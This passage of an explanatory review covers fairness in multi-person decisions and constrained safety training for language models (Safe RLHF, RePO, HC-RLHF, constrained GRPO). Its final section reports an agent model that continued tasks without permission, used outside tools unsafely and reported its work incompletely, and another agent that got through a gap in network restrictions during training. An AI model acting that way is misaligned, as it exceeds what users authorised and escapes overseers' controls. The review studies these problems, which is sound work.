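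FAIRO has one sub-policy per person. The sub-policy for the person with the lowest score raises, lowers or keeps the weight of that person's wishes in the shared decision until someone else has the lowest score. A low score can mean that a person has been getting their way too rarely or too often, so the sub-policy receives a signal that tells the two cases apart.

Zhao and colleagues tested FAIRO on heating a shared house, dividing scarce water among three households, and choosing when three learners in a virtual-reality class should use their headsets or take a break. This table shows the percentage of decisions that satisfied each of the three people or households late in training. "Averaging" means setting the mean preferred temperature, splitting the water equally, or choosing the middle-ranked option for the class.

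| Application | FAIRO | Taking turns | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 64.2, 64.9, 64.1 | 74.8, 78.5, 69.8 | 45.2, 50.6, 48.7 |
| Water | 54.0, 54.0, 53.5 | 49.6, 46.2, 59.6 | 21.4, 20.5, 49.5 |
| Virtual-reality class | 63.9, 64.7, 63.8 | 59.4, 67.1, 58.3 | 76.1, 82.1, 55.4 |

FAIRO made satisfaction nearly equal in all three applications. In the water and class applications, it also helped the person who did worst under turn-taking. But in the heated house, turn-taking satisfied every resident more often than FAIRO did, so FAIRO made satisfaction nearly equal there by leaving everyone worse off. Zhao and colleagues' main result, an average fairness improvement of 35%, doesn't show this because it measures how evenly the three people share the top fairness score.

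All the residents, households and learners in these tests were simulated. The residents' and households' activities determined what they wanted, and Zhao and colleagues based the three learners on data from 15 people who had watched lectures in virtual reality. FAIRO needed about 10,000 steps to settle, or roughly six weeks of simulated time in the house. The tests did not examine whether residents would prefer equal comfort to more comfort.

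### Asking the people who receive the decisions

Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, asked a small number of people about fairness. A simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating tasks to each participant and a teammate over eight rounds. Participants believed the teammate was a person in the next room, but it was a program. One version of the robot maximised output, and the other tried to equalise how much the two teammates contributed and how much they liked their tasks.

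The researchers' formula predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for the second robot. Six participants rated it 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for the efficient robot, and their teams completed fewer cookies with it (19.2 against 24.6). The most capable participants wanted more of the work they were best at, but the formula assigned them less of it to balance the team.

Chang and colleagues then rewrote the reward to put 70% of the weight on efficiency and 30% on "equity", meaning that people with more ability should get more of the work they like. Seven new participants rated this robot 5.00 for fairness on average and the efficient one 4.86. The researchers asked four of them which robot they would work with again, and two chose each. The difference in ratings is too small to show that the new reward is fairer, and every participant worked with the efficient robot first. The feedback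 also reached the robot only through the researchers, who decided what the ratings meant.

All seven participants in the second test were the stronger member of the team, so the new formula may simply suit strong players. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Claure and others in which weaker players got at most a quarter of the turns. Only the strong players considered this fair, but both groups found it fair when weaker players could get up to a third.

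Judgements may also depend on when the unequal treatment happens. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people play rounds of Space Invaders with a robot that helps one player more than another, then rate the robot's fairness at several points in a video of the game. Unlike a single rating at the end, repeated ratings like these could show an agent when a run of decisions starts to seem unfair.

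### Whose judgement should bind

Jung and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't define fairness alone, and that the people affected and experts who know the setting are better placed to do so. Affected people live with the results and may notice things that standard measures leave out. In Taka and colleagues' first study, 39 participants cut the weight on car ownership by 63% on average, a factor that the usual tests for discrimination would not check. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) had 18 people describe fairness in credit rating in their own words and then turn their ideas into measurable criteria. It argues that developers may misread people's values if they do the second step for them. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues found in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) that people could express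 their views fully after examining a system's data and predictions.

One objection is that affected people have a stake in the outcome they are judging, as the strong and weak players did. They may also want incompatible things. A defendant and a crime victim both have a stake in a prediction about reoffending, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each one's interests.

Experts can foresee effects that a borrower can't, such as the damage done by loans that people are unlikely to repay. They also know the law, which in many countries forbids discrimination whatever a panel thinks. But knowing a rule's consequences doesn't settle how to weigh them. Taka and colleagues count more than 20 fairness measures, many of which conflict, and choosing among them is a moral decision. Technical experts also may not know the setting well. Jung and colleagues cite research that found many machine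 learning practitioners are out of touch with the institutions that use their systems.

A representative panel has a better claim to speak for the public, and no single interest controls it. But a minority may bear most of the harm. In Jung and colleagues' formula, a constraint that 10% of a panel wants has one ninth the weight of one that 90% want. If the learner has to break one of the two, and breaking either by the same amount would affect accuracy equally, it will break the minority's. A veto for affected members, which Bechavod's algorithm allows, would prevent this, but members would no longer have equal votes. Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement either. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 people without AI expertise set limits on unfairness in credit rating. The limits were mostly strict but varied from person to person, so an average limit would be too loose for the strictest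 participants.

Any of these groups can also be prejudiced. In Taka and colleagues' first study, about a quarter of the participants gave feedback that made gender parity worse. They may have had another idea of fairness rather than a prejudice, but a learner would treat their feedback the same way in either case. With pairwise questions, a prejudiced participant can say that Black and white defendants aren't comparable, which leaves the classifier free to treat them differently. One-sided answers are riskier, because a participant can use them to require that one group always do at least as well as another.

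Hiding race from the panel would make such answers harder to give, but it would also stop participants from discounting a record that reflects heavy policing. *Elicited Adaptation* leaves race off its profile cards, but the task heading names the population the defendants come from, so the annotators still know it. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes using crowdworkers' judgements to decide whether race belongs in the definition of similarity. But if the crowdworkers share a prejudice, the definition will reflect it.

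A more promising safeguard is to combine the panel's answers with a rule that the panel can't relax, such as a legal limit on the difference in false alarms between groups. Jung and colleagues' algorithm can enforce both. It can always find a solution, because giving everyone the same prediction satisfies both the panel and the rule. But the more the panel's answers conflict with the rule, the closer the classifier may come to predicting the same thing for everyone, which would make it useless.

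## Language models trained under constraints from annotators

Most of the experiments so far relied on scripted evaluators or small panels, while language models learn from much larger collections of real people's judgements.

### A reply as an action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Annotators judge the finished reply rather than each token, so the reward and the cost arrive only after the last token. In effect, the whole reply is one action and the prompt is the state. The budget then limits the average cost per reply across all prompts.

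Annotators who must pick the better of two replies sometimes have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a reply with thorough instructions is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Pairs of annotators agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Random choices would agree half the time, so annotators still disagreed often on the separate questions.

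Judgements of helpfulness and safety also carry different information. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper on this kind of data, found no significant correlation between the learned helpfulness score and whether annotators considered a reply safe. There is therefore little reason to expect that training a model only to be helpful would make it safer.

### Two scores and a multiplier

Most later work starts from Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). Annotators first label each reply, calling it safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Then they compare replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Each prompt gets 3 to 6 replies, which gives 3 to 15 pairs.

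A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. A cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels together. If $y_w$ is the more harmful reply of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a reply labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The labels push harmful replies above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of 2 means that the model expects an annotator to call the reply harmful 88% of the time, and a cost of $-2$ means 12%. This is the design that Li and colleagues tested on robots as the plain Bradley-Terry method.

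Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

with $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the reply. Here $d$ is a safety margin that the designer chooses, so a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. Training also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, since chasing a learned score too hard makes the replies worse.

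### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of labelling and training on Alpaca-7B, a small model that could follow instructions but often gave harmful answers. From the second round on, researchers also tried prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and added the successful ones to the training data. On a separate set of test prompts, the share of replies that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

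The model also became more helpful. Human judges compared the final model's replies with those of the original model, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

They also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. This fits the results for robots and games, although this comparison used judgments from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rather than from people.

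The fall in harmful replies is large, but the judges applied the same kind of safety label that the model had trained on, so the test could miss the same harms as the training. The cost model was also imperfect. A version trained on data from all three rounds ranked 70% of test pairs correctly and used the sign of the cost to classify 86% of replies correctly as safe or harmful. The experiment covered only single questions and answers, so the results may not hold for harmful requests spread over several messages.

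Alpaca-7B is long out of date, and later work has changed most parts of the method but still separates helpfulness from harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text. The same paper also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the labelled data, and RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average. Other successors address harmful replies that the average cost hides, or uncertainty about that average.

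### How safe replies can pay for harmful ones

Suppose 90% of a model's replies have a cost of $-1$ and 10% have a cost of $+5$. The average is

$$0.9\times(-1) + 0.1\times 5 = -0.4,$$

so the model satisfies the constraint although one reply in ten is harmful. The delivery robot couldn't offset close passes in this way, because its cost was never below zero. If each harmful reply cost 1 and each safe one 0, the average here would be 0.1, which is simply the share of harmful replies.

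The problem gets worse as the safe replies become more cautious. If safe replies have a cost of $-1$, the constraint allows up to one in six replies to be harmful. If the model learns to hedge and refuse so much that its safe replies have a cost of $-4$, up to 44% can be harmful. Even if the designer then requires an average cost of $-1$ or less, up to a third can be harmful.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for safe replies offsetting harmful ones in a model's average cost. They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its replies were harmful. Further training with a limit on the average didn't make the model safer, because it already met that limit.

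### Counting only the harmful replies

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation or RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$. A safe reply then counts as zero however cautious it is. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example, the average rectified cost is $0.1\times5 = 0.5$, so the safe replies no longer hide the harmful ones.

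The weight $\lambda$ also works differently from a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\big\{\lambda_t + \alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)],\; \lambda_{\max}\big\}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful reply and never falls. For safe replies, training optimizes only helpfulness, so the model gains nothing by making them more cautious. For harmful replies, helpfulness has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost has a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is 4, these weights are 20% and 80%.

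Peng and colleagues prove that the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring every reply to have a cost of zero or less. In the proof, $\lambda$ can grow without limit, but the algorithm caps it to keep training stable. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, the method is an ordinary fixed penalty on harmful replies. A language model also normally gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so it could hardly meet the requirement exactly.

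RePO was tested on Alpaca-7B and on Llama3.2-3B, a newer but smaller model. SACPO, another method in the comparison, trains directly on preference data, handling safety and helpfulness in separate steps. The results in the middle columns come from the same cost model used in RePO's training.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, according to cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
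|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

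On Llama, Safe RLHF lowered the average cost to $-6.92$, far below the limit of zero, but the cost model classified 23% of the replies as harmful. RePO reduced that share to under 9% and kept the model about as helpful as before.

GPT-4 also rated RePO the safest, which suggests that the model did more than learn to score well on the cost model. But GPT-4 still rated 28% of the RePO replies on Alpaca unsafe, although the method is meant to produce none. Part of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and the cost model's comes from the prompts, since GPT-4 mostly rated replies to prompts from other datasets. The difference in prompts also makes it hard to compare the 51% for Safe RLHF with the 2.45% of replies that Dai and colleagues' annotators found harmful.

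Peng and colleagues say the comparison isolates the effect of ignoring negative costs. It doesn't quite do so on Alpaca, because they used other teams' published Safe RLHF and SACPO models. The Llama results are better evidence, since Peng's team ran all three methods itself.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalises $\max(\mathbb{E}[C],0)$, the rectified average cost, instead of the average of the rectified costs. In the example with one harmful reply in ten, the average is $-0.4$, so this penalty is zero. The paper defends limiting the average by arguing that enforcing safety on each reply means optimising for the worst possible reply, which makes training brittle. This objection doesn't fully apply to RePO, which averages over all the harmful replies, so the worst one alone doesn't determine the penalty.

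*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also raises a problem with multipliers. Their guarantees often hold for the average of all the policies during training, as in the example of the two routes. A robot can pick one of its old policies at random before each crossing, but averaging the billions of parameters of several language models doesn't produce a model with their average behaviour.

### A test that can reject the model

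RePO and Safe RLHF both return a model at the end of training, however uncertain its measured safety. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add the option of returning no model at all. Their method, HC-RLHF, works in three steps:

1. It sets aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. It trains a model on the remaining prompts, under a stricter cost limit than the real one.
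3. It measures the costs of the model's replies to the test prompts. If it can be confident that the true average is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The test doesn't rely on the measured average alone, because a lucky sample can make a model look safer than it is. With $m$ test replies, an average cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, it calculates the upper bound

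$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-test and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of releasing an unsafe model. The model passes if $U$ is at or below the limit $\tau$. (The printed algorithm compares the bound on the raw cost with zero, which is correct only if $\tau$ is zero.)

The model with one harmful reply in ten has an average of $-0.4$ and a standard deviation of about 1.8. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 30 test replies, the bound is $+0.04$ and the model fails. With 100 replies, the bound is $-0.17$ and the model passes. The extra data makes the estimate of the average more certain, but one reply in ten is still harmful, so HC-RLHF doesn't solve the problem of safety compensation.

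A model trained until it barely met the limit would often fail the test. Training also checks the cost so many times that some improvements will be luck. HC-RLHF therefore trains under a pessimistic constraint,

$$\bar C + K(\delta)\,s \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

with $B$ as the number of replies in a training batch and $n_s$ as the number reserved for the test. The factors 4 and 2 worked well in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments. With batches of 100 and 4,000 test replies, $K$ is about 0.56. If the standard deviation were 1.8, the average cost in training would have to be $-1.0$ or less. A few very harmful replies raise the standard deviation, so this constraint does discourage them somewhat, even though the final test permits them.

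### What the guarantee covers

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe model is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. They acknowledge that users may reword requests to avoid detection and that harmful requests may become more common.

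The guarantee limits the chance that a training attempt produces an unsafe model that passes the test to 10%, but a model that has passed can be more than 10% likely to be unsafe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, nearly one in ten might pass by luck, and all of those would be unsafe. A team that kept training new models until one passed would then eventually release an unsafe one. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of a wrong pass, would produce at least one wrong pass 65% of the time.

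Returning no model counts as safe by definition. In practice, the designer may then go back to the model from before safety training, as Chittepu and colleagues suggest. If that model resembles the untrained ones in Peng and colleagues' tests, more than half of its replies to such prompts would be harmful.

Choosing the limit is a more basic difficulty. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Their main experiments use a limit of zero, but comparisons alone can't establish that zero is the boundary between safe and harmful replies. The test can therefore show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but not that annotators would find that average acceptable.

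### How HC-RLHF performed

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with 1,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.1$. No run returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model passed the test, so although the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked, it doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

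They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B under five cost limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. They ran each method once per limit, so Safe RLHF might have succeeded on another attempt.

GPT-4 then compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's replies more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25, a lead that could be due to chance. The results are encouraging, but no human annotators judged the final models.

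### The same test for fairness

The three-step structure comes from the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and others introduced in 2019 to provide guarantees about both safety and fairness. The same year, a group including Blossom Metevier, one of HC-RLHF's lead authors, applied it to fairness in contextual bandits. Replacing the cost with a measure of unfairness turns the safety test into a fairness test.

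Suppose a lender's rule allows group A's approval rate to exceed group B's by at most 5 percentage points. In a held-out test, the program approves 60% of group A and 57% of group B, a gap of 3 points. With 500 applicants per group and $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound on the gap is 7 points, so the lender gets no new policy. With 5,000 per group, the bound is 4.3 points and the policy passes. Small groups therefore make any policy harder to approve, although such rules are often meant to protect them. The lender would need a second test to limit the gap in both directions.

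A language model could have an acceptable average cost and still be unfair to some groups. In the earlier example, all the replies that cost $+5$ might go to the 10% of users who write in a minority language. The overall average would still be $-0.4$, but every reply to those users would be harmful. If a designer instead limited the average cost for each language separately, the model would fail the test for the minority language. With ten languages, each test would need $\delta = 0.01$ to keep the total chance of a wrong pass below 10%.

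Setting separate limits for users wouldn't settle disagreements among annotators, because a single cost model will mostly learn the majority's view, as the pooled reward did in Lin and Brown's experiments. The designer could train a cost model for each group of annotators and impose a limit on each, but that would give every group a veto.

### Keeping the multiplier's intended weight

The training algorithm can distort the multiplier even when the costs and limits are right. Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of replies to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Using the group's average avoids training a second network to estimate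 how good a typical reply is.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) reports a problem that arises when the score combines a reward with constraints. Suppose a model writes ten replies, one of which breaks a rule. The rewards have a standard deviation of 4. The cost is 1 for the reply that breaks the rule and 0 for the others, so its standard deviation is 0.3. The reward and the constraint each have a weight of 0.5.

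If GRPO combines reward and cost before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, the one with larger numbers dominates. If reward and cost are unrelated in this group, a reward one standard deviation above average raises a reply's normalized total by 1.0, while breaking the rule lowers it by only 0.22. The reward's effective weight is about 13 times the constraint's, although the designer weighted them equally.

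Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and the cost separately, and only then combines them:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda_C\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}.$$

Now the same above-average reward adds 0.5, and breaking the rule subtracts 1.5. Raising the multiplier also has a predictable effect, because it no longer changes a standard deviation that the reward and all the constraints share. The method doesn't solve exactly the same problem as the original multiplier formula, since the rescaling changes the balance between reward and cost.

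The distortion can also make an agent too cautious. In a small grid world with lava and a battery, Girgis and colleagues allowed each kind of violation 1% of the time. With the usual order of operations, violations fell almost to zero even though the multipliers were small. With separate scaling, the agent used more of the 1% allowance and trained more steadily.

They then trained a model to plan routes for a simulated car, with the target that it stay in the drivable area in 99% of scenarios. It did so in 78.9% of scenarios before reinforcement learning, 88.7% after training with the usual order and 92.8% after training with separate scaling. Separate scaling still fell short of the target, so a better-behaved multiplier doesn't guarantee that the model meets the constraint.

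The language test used school mathematics problems. The model was rewarded for short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in the right format. This table shows the share of correct answers. Of the three methods, only PPO-Lagrangian trains a second network.

| Model size (parameters) | PPO-Lagrangian | Combine, then scale | Scale, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
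| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate scaling gave more correct answers than the usual order at every size, but for the largest model it only matched the older method. Programs checked all the constraints in these tests. A cost model trained on annotators' labels would make mistakes, and standardising could magnify them. If the cost model wrongly flags one reply in a group of ten, that reply gets the full penalty of 1.5.

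Standardising also removes any cost that all the replies share. If all ten replies to a prompt are harmful, each one's cost equals the average, so the cost term is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt about avoiding harm. The multiplier still rises, but that only helps on prompts where some replies are safe.

### An agent that exceeded its authority

When a language model can use tools, a harmful action may be a command it runs on someone's computer. The restriction then limits the model to what the user has authorised, and annotators can't tell from the final reply alone whether the model stayed within those limits.

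In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks that it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

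Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The trade-off resembles the conflict between reward and constraint, since a model that learns to get past obstacles may also act without permission. But Digital Trends reported that OpenAI still had to investigate the cause. The case shows that a trained restriction can fail in a highly capable model. It doesn't show which training method failed, or whether OpenAI had used a budget, a multiplier or a fixed penalty.

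OpenAI's decision resembles HC-RLHF's "No Solution Found", because the tests took place before release and the company was willing to withhold the model. For GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, and monitoring of everything the agent does. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, and whether that is fair depends on how accurately OpenAI flags users.

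Restrictions outside the model can fail too. Digital Trends described another incident in which an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during training, much as the Road Runner agent found a position its Blocker didn't cover. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused similar work on its most capable models.
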